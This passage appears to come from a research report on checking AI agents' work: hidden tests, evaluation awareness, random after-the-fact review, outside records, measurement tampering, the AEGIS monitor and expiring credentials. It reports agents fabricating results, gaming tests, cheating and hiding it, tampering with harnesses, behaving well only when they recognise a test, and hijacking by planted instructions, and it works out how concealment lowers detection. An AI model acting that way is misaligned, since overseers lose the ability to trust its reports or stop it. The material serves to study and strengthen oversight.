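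*Held-out tests*, which the agent never sees, are effective against fabrications tailored to the visible checks. If a hidden test cut the pass rate of fabricated tables to 20%, honest work would have an advantage of 0.70 points even if the company caught no one. Thaman used hidden recalculation in both the ordinary and the hardened environments, so the 88% reduction doesn't measure its effect. The results do suggest that a hidden test can make an uncertain agent more inclined to try a fabrication, even when the test denies credit for it. In tasks with several linked steps, shortcuts became much more common at the fifth step, the first one where agents could not check their own work against the criteria.

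Hidden tests also can't detect when an agent has obtained a correct result improperly. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make real software run faster. Up to 30% of a model's attempts gamed the benchmark in ways that the correctness tests missed, so its designers added an AI judge with written criteria to detect those attempts.

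To know whether such checks catch enough, an overseer must estimate their catch rate. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses them. An overseer could do the same and count how many of those uses the ordinary inspection finds. The estimate would apply only to shortcuts like the planted ones, so it would probably be too high for kinds that nobody had thought of.

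### Inoculation prompting

Gaming in training can also affect what an agent does elsewhere. The experiments in *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models to game tasks where this caused only minor harm. The rate of successful gaming on tasks with serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which would help the behaviour carry over. Anthropic found a broader effect in 2025, when models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

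One way to limit this spread is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that gaming the task is acceptable. A model that then games it is following instructions, so training doesn't reward it for breaking them. In Anthropic's experiments, a one-line change of this kind reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the models still gamed nearly all the training tasks. Rogero writes that the reason it works is not well understood and that later research has found gaps, including misbehaviour that survives but appears only in particular contexts. Anthropic's researchers recommend it as one of several layers of defence.

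Inoculation may make an agent less likely to cause harm outside a health test, but it doesn't make fabricated work less likely to pass. A pass therefore gives an overseer no better evidence that the agent did the work.

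## Checks that an agent can recognise

Suppose the company closes every loophole in its refund test, so that the agent can pass only by doing the work honestly. A pass then shows that the agent works honestly during tests. NIST uses the term *external validity* for whether a result carries over to conditions outside the test. If the agent can recognise a test and behaves well only in tests, it will pass as reliably as a healthy agent, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not help distinguish the two.

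### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. The cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but in normal driving those with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the limit, and those with 3.0-litre engines up to nine times.

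The laboratory instruments worked, they measured the right car, and nobody altered the results. But a clean car and one rigged to cheat both passed, so more tests of the same kind would not have distinguished them.

Researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on the road with portable instruments attached to the exhaust and found far more nitrogen oxides than expected from the laboratory results. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators discovered the software after this independent analysis. Regulators issued their first notice in September 2015, about seven years after the first cars went on sale. A week later, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such software to its checks. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of \$2.8 billion.

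Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote their rule for recognising emissions tests. During training, a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and it may or may not act on that recognition.

### The arithmetic of random checks

A company might mix checks into its agent's ordinary requests at random. Let *q* be the probability that a request is a check, *d* the probability that a check detects misbehaviour, and *r* the probability that the agent recognises a check and therefore behaves well. At each opportunity to misbehave, the company catches the agent with probability

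$$q \cdot d \cdot (1-r),$$

and over *n* opportunities it catches the agent at least once with probability

$$1 - \bigl(1 - q\,d\,(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

The table uses *q* = 5%, *d* = 90% and 100 opportunities.

| Share of checks the agent recognises | Chance of catching it at least once |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 99% | 4% |

If the agent recognises 95% of checks, a perfect detector would raise the chance of detection only from 20% to 22%. Cutting recognition to 90% would raise it from 20% to 36%. To restore a 99% chance by checking more often, the company would have to make every request a check. After a clean record, an overseer's initial 1% suspicion would fall to about 0.01% if the agent recognised no checks, but only to 0.8% if it recognised 95% of them.

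The formula assumes that the agent behaves well whenever it recognises a check and misbehaves otherwise. It also assumes that the agent's chance of recognising each check is independent of the others, which may be badly wrong. Suppose an overseer thinks the agent is equally likely to recognise every check or none. Putting *r* = 50% into the formula gives a 90% chance of catching the agent, but the true figure is about 50%, because the checks have a 99% chance of catching it if it recognises none of them and no chance if it recognises them all.

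The agent may also mistake ordinary requests for checks and behave well on those too. If it is as likely to mistake an ordinary request for a check as it is to recognise a real one, its behaviour on the checks is a fair sample of its behaviour overall. An overseer therefore needs to know both rates.

### How often models notice

Models are good at spotting tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which leading models scored up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5.

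In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of conventional tests as tests, but mislabelled only 5.38% of real conversations that way. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved students asking for help with assignments or users trying out the model.

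A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about testing unprompted, so researchers also search its written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, put the rate of such remarks at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model. Later rates come from *system cards*, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from both OpenAI and Apollo. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

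| Setting | What counted as awareness | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | Remarks in the reasoning | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% |
| OpenAI's replays of real coding tasks | Remarks in the reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |
| Anthropic's automated audits | Internal signs of awareness linked to a choice | Claude Opus 5: 32% | Claude Mythos 5.2: 43% |

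The rows use different tests and measures, so comparisons are meaningful mainly within a row. Astra's rate in Apollo's tests rose to 50.6% at OpenAI's highest reasoning setting. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a similar increase in Chinese models, from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months.

Whether a model recognises a test can depend as much on the kind of test as on the model. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of Williams and colleagues' tests for scheming, 1.2% of their tests for reward hacking, and none of their tests of ability.

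Remarks in a model's reasoning give only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it can do so without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models with *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In every model, a probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two, but not that they use it.

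### Noticing and acting

The *r* in the formula is the chance that the agent notices a check multiplied by the chance that noticing makes it behave well. If an agent notices 95% of checks but behaves well because of it in only half of those, *r* is 47.5%, and the company still catches it 91% of the time. Most published rates measure only noticing. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring *r*, since they count cases where awareness affected a choice, but cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

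Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar decisions in real use. The tests gave agents long tasks in which they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured moved the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

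Other researchers have also found that knowing it is being tested does not, by itself, change a model's behaviour much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. Anthropic found only modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5, although that model mentioned testing much more often than earlier ones.

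A newer model may be different. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its use of the shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line also told the model what the benchmark measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

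Researchers with access to a model's internals can suppress the signals associated with tests and see whether its behaviour changes. According to Hobbhahn, when Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. A system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that a later Claude model misbehaved moderately more after researchers suppressed one such signal. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the increase. Compared with remarks in a model's reasoning, these experiments are better evidence that its good behaviour in tests depends partly on recognising them.

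A model may also behave worse because it thinks its environment isn't real. In UK AISI's simulations of security work, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked systems outside its assignment, and it often considered that the setting might be simulated. The institute couldn't tell how much this influenced Astra's behaviour. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed the targets were fake, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of danger. But models from other developers had earlier mistaken parts of real environments for simulations and then gone out of bounds, so the same belief can also cause harm outside a test.

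Because the effect can go either way, an evaluator can't correct a good score by subtracting a fixed amount. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, Apollo still concluded that, with so much awareness and so little time for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Anthropic made a similar judgement in 2025, when it withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because it didn't trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

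### Making a check look like ordinary work

The most direct remedy is to build checks from real work. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these replays as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% of real conversations it mislabelled as tests.

The replays also predicted behaviour after release better than OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts. In the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. The replays were less reliable at predicting the rate itself. One kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted, mostly because the replay environment differed from the real one.

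Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools have to respond. Letting the agent act on live systems during a test could cause the harm the test was meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. At first, a judge comparing a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge who was guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

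The figure was 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of testing in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's own tendencies. Still, a replay that seems realistic to one model may not seem realistic to its successor. When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned testing, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so remarks about testing don't account for its better behaviour.

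Replays can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Replays work best with private conversations, which outside auditors lack. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats instead, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Confirming that a test is realistic is also circular, as *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out. The evaluator needs to know how the model behaves in real use, which is what the test was supposed to predict.

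It takes an overseer less work to hide which items count towards the score, or to keep the questions unpublished. But an agent can still recognise unpublished questions as test questions. GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% and 99.5% of the transcripts from two private tests as tests, about the same as for public ones. Hiding which items count works only if the scored and unscored items look alike.

*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing details of specific tests and oversight methods from models' training text. This could make it harder for a model to work out what a check is meant to detect, which seems to matter more than whether it notices the check. Cam considers the filtering technically feasible but says the case for it still rests mainly on intuition and conceptual arguments.

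Developers could instead train models not to mention testing. Hobbhahn warns that this might make models' awareness of being tested less visible without making it less common. In that case, the overseer would lose a sign that a model had recognised a test.

### Choosing after the work is done

An overseer doesn't need to disguise checks if it reviews ordinary work and chooses which pieces to review only after the agent has finished them. Even a more capable agent can't tell while it is working which pieces will be reviewed, because the overseer hasn't chosen them yet. This reduces *r* to zero. A company that reviews 5% of the work, and detects 90% of the misbehaviour in what it reviews, has a 99% chance of catching an agent that misbehaves 100 times.

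The random draw has to happen after the work. If the company draws up the list in advance and stores it, the agent might find it or someone might leak it. A seed that the agent can guess would cause the same problem as predictable attestation times.

If the agent knows that the company reviews 5% of its work, it can behave well throughout, as the company wants, or make its misbehaviour harder for reviewers to see. If concealment cut *d* from 90% to 10%, the chance of catching the agent in 100 opportunities would fall from 99% to 39%. Choosing what to review after the work is done hides the timing of a review from the agent, but doesn't make reviewers better at spotting misbehaviour.

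Later review also comes too late to prevent harm. With a 4.5% chance of detection each time, the company would catch the agent at its 22nd act of misbehaviour on average. An agent that copied the whole customer database to a stranger in one go would have a 95.5% chance of escaping notice, and catching it wouldn't bring the data back. Actions that can't be undone need approval before they happen. Later review is better suited to catching frequent misconduct where each act is minor, or to estimating how common misconduct is. The Transluce study of coding sessions that Rogero cites also reviewed real work after the fact.

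Reviewers can judge only what the record contains, so the company should draw its sample from records that other systems keep rather than from the agent's own log.

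## Independent measurements outside the agent's reach

When the refund agent pays a customer, money leaves the company's account and the bank records the payment, regardless of what the agent writes in its own log. An overseer can use effects like this to check an agent's work without relying on the agent's own report. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), an analysis of attacks on agent systems, finds that the risk is greatest when the workflow that supplies the evidence also benefits from the conclusion. It adds that a log is evidence of the events it records, but not of the intent behind them.

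An outside record can still fail if the agent can change it or does harm that never appears in it.

| Record | Who can write to it | Harm that may leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic log on separate network equipment | Whoever administers that equipment | Misuse inside one machine, or inside permitted encrypted traffic |
| Power or compute meter | Whoever runs the building or the job accounts | Anything that takes little computation |
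| The receiving party's ledger | The receiving party | Harm to anyone else |
| Physical inspection | The inspector, and anyone who can edit the report | Changes to data alone |

### Traffic, power, ledgers and inspections

Encryption hides a message's content, but network equipment can still count the bytes and record where they went. Suppose the customer database holds a million records of one kilobyte each, and the agent normally sends 50 megabytes a day. Copying the whole database would add a gigabyte, or twenty days' worth of traffic, but copying a hundred records would add only 0.2% to one day's traffic, too little to notice. Checking traffic against a list of permitted destinations would reveal even the small copy if it went somewhere not on the list.

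*Resource metering* compares the electricity or processor time that a machine uses with what its approved work should need. Eight graphics processors that draw 700 watts each use about 940 kilowatt-hours in a week. If the approved jobs account for only 700 kilowatt-hours, something else used the rest. Metering is good at detecting a large hidden computation, such as an unauthorised training run. It is nearly useless for detecting data theft, because sending the database over a one-gigabit link takes eight seconds and a few watt-hours at most. A meter also can't distinguish an approved job from an unapproved one that draws the same power.

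The list of approved jobs should come from the scheduler that assigns them, not from the agent. Processor-hour accounts are software records, so an agent with administrator rights may be able to edit them. A power meter that reports to the building's system is harder for the agent to reach.

The agent can add to a bank's ledger only by making a payment, and payments are what the overseer wants to know about, so a bank's receipt would strengthen an action evidence package. But an improper refund looks the same in the ledger as a proper one. To tell them apart, the company has to match payments to requests that really came from customers. A ledger also doesn't help if its owner took part in the misconduct, and a stranger who received stolen records is unlikely to report it.

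An inspector can count the machines in a room, look for undeclared cables and disks, and read the power meter directly. Software can't change what is in the room, but it might alter the inspector's report once someone types it into a computer. Inspections are slow and infrequent, and they can't detect an agent that altered only data.

### A record that coding agents couldn't edit

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested what such a record adds for coding agents, using tasks from *ImpossibleBench* that an agent can pass only by cheating. Each agent worked in an isolated container, while the host machine outside it reran the tests, counted network traffic and kept a signed log of every tool call.

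In Ghosh's study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120. Fixed rules applied to the outside record caught 27 of the study's 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. A cheat was therefore about half as likely as an honest pass to get a clean result (a likelihood ratio of about 0.52), even though the agents couldn't touch the record. A language model that read the same record caught all 55 cheats. The rules missed cheats that were in the record but didn't match any pattern Ghosh had written down.

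The model also caught all 55 when it read only the agents' final reports, because every agent admitted the cheat when asked for a report. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus disclosed none of their 52 cheats. Asking these agents would have revealed as much as keeping the record, but that wouldn't work with an agent that lies. In a scripted demonstration, editing the agent's own transcript hid actions from a simple stand-in for the judge, while the signed record still contained them. Sonnet never altered its transcript in 40 trial runs. Ghosh concludes that a judge is still needed and should read the outside record.

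Adding "This session is recorded" to Sonnet's instructions cut its cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 6, without measurably reducing its success on the original, solvable tasks. Forbidding the specific kind of cheating left only one case.

### Measurement tampering

An overseer who doubts one instrument can add others. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) models a false reading as a fault that changes only that reading. A real change in a system can also affect everything that depends on it. If a server's power meter drops to zero while the server still gives off heat and sends traffic, the meter is probably wrong. An agent trying to hide something therefore has to make all the instruments agree.

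*Measurement tampering* means manipulating several measurements so that they indicate a good outcome when the real one is bad. It is a kind of specification gaming, and it is especially harmful because overseers tend to trust measurements that agree.

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that used no AI, attacked uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. One version recorded normal sensor readings and replayed them to the control system while it put the machines under damaging pressure. All the operators' displays received their data through equipment the malware controlled, so comparing one display with another would not have helped. International inspectors, who counted the machines on site, did record the removal of about 1,000 centrifuges around the start of 2010, although they could not determine the cause from the count.

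A nonce prevents replay in attestation, and engineers have proposed a physical equivalent for sensors. The controller makes small random changes to the process, such as nudging a valve, and checks that the readings respond. An earlier recording wouldn't contain the right response. An attacker can still defeat the check by also taking over the controller, or by calculating a convincing response in time.

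### The 2023 benchmark

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, asked whether a model that can predict measurements also contains usable information about which of them are false. They built four datasets, each with a true outcome and several imperfect measurements of it.

| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A simulated diamond is still there after a short program runs | Three checks of the vault | Several methods clearly beat the simple ones |
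| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | Three inquiries by an auditor | One method did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | A text meets a given condition | Three properties of an edited version | Modest improvement |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | Results of its test cases | No method beat the simple ones |

Each dataset has a *trusted* part, where situations are simple enough to rule out tampering, and a wider *untrusted* part, where some measurements are false but no labels show which. This split mimics a likely problem in practice, where overseers may understand what an agent does early in training, when it imitates people, but lose track once it learns its own strategies.

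The score is again the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, here a real success above a fake one whose measurements all look good. The simple methods trained a model on the trusted cases alone, or trained it to predict all the measurements and used its confidence. The others looked for a more specific signal:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a linear probe to separate trusted cases from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other.
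- *Dirtiness probing* separates trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake successes look stranger than real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the information about whether all measurements look good, then trains a classifier on what remains.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* leaves out the untrusted cases where all measurements look good when it trains the overall prediction.

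Probing for evidence was the best method on most of the datasets. It assumes that agents sometimes fail when they try to tamper, leaving two instruments in disagreement, and that successful tampering resembles these failures inside the model. In one analysis of the diamond data, it scored 0.93, against 0.91 for dirtiness probing and 0.89 for exclusion fine-tuning. Roger and colleagues say in one place that these methods come close to a classifier trained on the true answers and in another that they do not, so the remaining gap is hard to judge.

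The results are encouraging for 2023, but they are weak evidence of how the methods would perform against a capable agent, because the researchers wrote the tampering into the data and no model tried to avoid detection. Two of the datasets contain no bungled tampering attempts that leave strong evidence, which may explain the poor results on them. The best method failed on a variant of the stories that made the evidence obvious. It may have learned to predict whether an overseer would find evidence rather than whether tampering had occurred, a difference that matters most when the tampering is done well.

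### Later results

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) ran the evidence probe again on two of the four datasets. It scored 0.985 on the diamond data and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the 2023 scores of 0.95 and 0.86 that they quote. They caution against comparing the figures directly, because the difference may come from how each team trained the underlying model.

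The differences look small but could matter a lot in practice. Suppose an overseer sets the threshold so that 5% of fake successes get through, and that the scores of real and fake successes follow bell curves of equal width. The drawback is then the share of real successes that the overseer rejects.

| Detector's score | Real successes rejected |
|---|---|
| 0.86 | 55% |
| 0.93 | 33% |
| 0.961 | 20% |
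| 0.985 | 8% |

Daniels and colleagues also tested their own method, ACE, which doesn't use the untrusted measurements. It trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted cases and disagree on some of the others, so that one may learn the true outcome and the other the measurements. ACE came within 0.01 of the evidence probe on the diamond data and beat the simple methods by a wide margin on the stories. The researchers suggest ACE may help when an agent is sophisticated enough never to leave a failed attempt behind.

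More recent work looks for tampering in agents' behavior. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, the best three of six models scored about 0.96 and the weakest scored 0.82. The stronger models were nearly perfect at detecting direct interference with the reward but did worst on a small set of cases where agents exploited their environment. A detector with a high average score could therefore still miss an agent that has learned this kind of exploit.

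Self-improving agents, which rewrite the program around their own model, pose an extra problem because that program often contains the scoring and record-keeping. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) planted pairs of harmful and harmless edits in real code changes and had models classify them. Claude Opus 5 was right 90.4% of the time. They then used GPT-5.6 Luna, which had scored 89.6%, to audit the published runs of five systems. It flagged tampering in 18.3% to 84.6% of iterations, depending on the system.

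Nobody checked those reports against a known answer. When Luna had to locate the tampering itself, it wrongly flagged 6.3% of the planted harmless edits, and one iteration can contain many edits, so the true rates could be well below the reported ones. Even so, an overseer has little reason to store scores where the agent can rewrite them if they could be kept on a separate machine.

### How much a shared cause costs

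Suppose an agent can fool each of three instruments with probability 0.1. If the instruments are independent, it fools all three with probability 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 0.001. But suppose 20% of each instrument's risk comes from one cause that defeats all three together. That cause has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the agent fools all three with probability at least 0.02, which is twenty times the probability for independent instruments.

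In general, let *p* be the chance of fooling one instrument, *β* the share of that risk that comes from the common cause, and *n* the number of instruments. The chance of fooling them all is

$$\beta p + (1-\beta p)\left(\frac{(1-\beta)p}{1-\beta p}\right)^n.$$

| Instruments | No shared cause | 5% shared | 20% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
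| 10 | 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.005 | 0.020 |

With 20% shared, going from three instruments to ten gains almost nothing. Reducing the shared part to 5% makes three instruments better than ten with 20% shared. Adding instruments also increases false alarms. If each one raises a false alarm on 1% of days and the overseer responds to an alarm from any of them, three produce a false alarm on about 3% of days.

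The shared part is usually in the arrangements around the instruments rather than in the instruments themselves. Typical examples are:

- one administrator account that can edit every log;
- one model that judges every channel, so that whatever misleads it affects every verdict;
- one database behind several displays that look independent;
- one supplier whose software update reaches every instrument;
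- one network link that carries all the readings.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that grades an agent's work again and compares the new grade with the agent's claim of success. Another of the system's checks uses the same new grade, so the paper warns that the two checks are not independent evidence. An error in that grade can make both checks wrong.

Nobody can measure *β* precisely for an agent that hasn't yet tried to fool anything. But an overseer can trace each reading from the sensor to the person who acts on it and note every account, machine and model that appears on more than one path. The same check applies to the proposed fix for gray failure, collecting reports from a system's users, because those reports may all pass through one server.

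### AEGIS

AEGIS, which Li and colleagues built for agents on supercomputers, checks an agent's actions against limits derived from its authorised job. The limits cover the files it may read or change, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may run, the time and memory it may use, and the data it may share with other agents. A person can write the limits, start from a template, or have a language model infer them from the job description. AEGIS signs the limits and ties them to the job's number, so nobody can substitute looser ones without detection.

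In AEGIS, a program on each computer monitors the agent's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. Every second it sends a signed report to a central verifier, which checks the report against the agent's limits and looks for patterns across the cluster. For example, the verifier raises an alert if one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterwards. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its file access, suspend it, or end it and withdraw its credentials.

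Li and colleagues tested four ways of hijacking an agent: instructions hidden in shared files, instructions left by another user's job on the same computer, a compromised tool, and several agents working together. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds. The delay was half the reporting interval because the researchers started each attack halfway through one. With a report every ten seconds, the delay rose to five seconds.

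| Defence | Attacks detected in the controlled comparison |
|---|---|
| AEGIS | 4 of 4 |
| Data-leak monitoring on the network | 2 of 4 |
| Auditing of file access | 2 of 4 |
| Strict isolation | 2 of 4 |
| Analysis of each agent separately | 0 of 4 |

The attacks sent out only 50 to 519 bytes before detection because they were small. A ten-gigabit link can carry more than 600 megabytes in half a second, so a fast agent could do far more damage before the first report. AEGIS also raised no alerts during 42 harmless actions, but that is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7% per action. Such a rate would be far too high for a busy cluster, so the false-alarm rate needs to be measured in a much larger trial.

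Another experiment removed AEGIS's specialised checks one at a time: the data-volume limit, the sensitive-file check, the comparison across agents, and the list of known hostile instructions. Each removal let exactly one attack through. The four checks therefore widened the range of attacks AEGIS could detect, but in that experiment they didn't back each other up. They could also fail together, because they all depend on the same operating-system kernel, monitoring program and job scheduler. Li and colleagues assume that attackers control none of these.

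Anything an agent does within its limits counts as compliant, however harmful. An agent allowed to read a genetic dataset and write a results file can write false results, and AEGIS will log a permitted read and a permitted write. The refund agent could also pay people who were owed nothing, using the right tool and an approved bank. For this kind of misconduct, a clean report is about as likely if the agent misbehaved as if it didn't, so its likelihood ratio is near 1.

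Tighter limits reduce the harm an agent can do without breaking them. A daily refund cap of \$2,000 would limit the loss to that amount, though it would also block legitimate refunds on a busy day. But no limit on files, addresses or amounts can specify which customers deserve a refund. Someone has to repeat the analysis to find a false result in the genetic data, and check the claim with the customer to find an improper refund.

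## Permission that expires unless the overseer renews it

Suppose the company finds that its refund agent has been making improper payments and wants to stop it. A stop command has to reach the agent, any helper agents it has started, and every service that accepts their credentials. In some schemes, the overseer instead keeps sending a signal that renews the agent's permission, and the permission lapses when the signal stops. The overseer can then stop the agent by withholding the signal, even if the network is down or the agent ignores commands.

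### Leases and short-lived certificates

Expiring permission is an old idea in distributed systems. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) applies it to computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A *lease* lets a computer rely on its copy for a fixed time, during which the server won't change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes, the server waits for the lease to run out. Crashes and lost messages therefore cause delays but no errors. A faulty clock is more serious, because a computer whose clock runs slow may keep using an expired lease.

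With shorter leases, a system recovers from crashes sooner but needs more renewals. Gray and Cheriton calculated that 10-second leases in one system would give the server only 4.5% more traffic than leases that never expired. For widely shared files, they suggested that the server broadcast renewals to everyone and withdraw a lease by leaving it out of the next broadcast.

Website certificates work in a similar way. A certificate links a site's encryption key to its domain name. If someone steals the key, the owner can revoke the certificate, but many browsers go on accepting it until it expires. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, explains that the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt therefore offers certificates that last 160 hours, so a thief can use a stolen key for less than a week instead of up to 90 days.

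### Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials

An agent that starts other agents is harder to stop. It might give fifty helpers access tokens that last an hour, and if the operator then shuts it down, the helpers can keep working until their tokens expire. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes that each parent agent send signed heartbeats to its children, and that services refuse any child without a recent one. In Microsoft's proposal, the agent sends the heartbeat to its overseer.

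1. The parent divides time into numbered *epochs*, 10 seconds long by default. In each epoch it signs a hash of its public heartbeat key and the epoch number, and sends the result to its children.
2. When a child wants to use a service, the service sends it a nonce. The child signs the nonce, the epoch number and the parent's signature together, using its own key.
3. The service compares the epoch number with its own clock and refuses the child if the heartbeat is more than three epochs old. It then checks the parent's signature, the child's signature, and a hash in the child's credential that ties the child to that parent.

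The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can refuse a child without contacting a central server. After the parent stops, a child keeps its access for at most

$$W \le F + h + \epsilon,$$

where *F* is the freshness window, *h* the heartbeat interval and *ε* the clock error. With a 30-second window, 10-second heartbeats and accurate clocks, the limit is 40 seconds. A clock error of one second raises it to 41.

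The interval matters because a heartbeat stays valid until its last permitted epoch ends. Suppose the parent sends the heartbeat for epoch 10 at 100 seconds, and services accept it through epoch 13, which ends at 140 seconds. The children keep their access for about 40 seconds if the operator stops the parent just after 100 seconds, or for about 30 if the stop comes just before 110.

Deochake describes the scheme as a 90-fold improvement over an hour-long token. Compared with certificates that last five minutes, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

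### What the tests found

At the default settings, Deochake measured 39.2 seconds of continued access. A larger test used faster settings, with a limit of 20 seconds, on a hierarchy of 49 agents made up of one root, 3 coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake stopped the root, the other 48 all lost access within 16.0 seconds. The three levels lost access at about the same time, so the delay did not grow with depth, although services have more signatures to check in a deeper hierarchy. In a smaller three-level test with an 8-second limit, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, but the excess may only reflect how often the test retried.

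Another test used five workers running on a real language model, GPT-4o-mini. After Deochake stopped their orchestrator (the parent agent that directs them), they made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. With hour-long tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds that the test lasted. At about four calls a second, the workers could make around 160 calls in a 40-second window, and a single call could delete a database. A worker instructed to ignore authentication errors kept trying after the window closed, but all ten of its attempts failed.

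### What the limit assumes

Deochake assumes that the parent's heartbeat key sits in protected hardware, because anyone who copied it could renew the children's permission indefinitely. But in Deochake's main scenario, the parent is the agent that has gone wrong, and it runs the loop that requests the signatures, so it can keep renewing their permission without copying the key. An overseer worried about the parent should run the loop on a machine the parent cannot control.

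Errors in the services' clocks also affect access. When a service's clock ran 30 seconds slow, access continued for 70 seconds. A fast clock makes heartbeats look older than they are, which causes false refusals.

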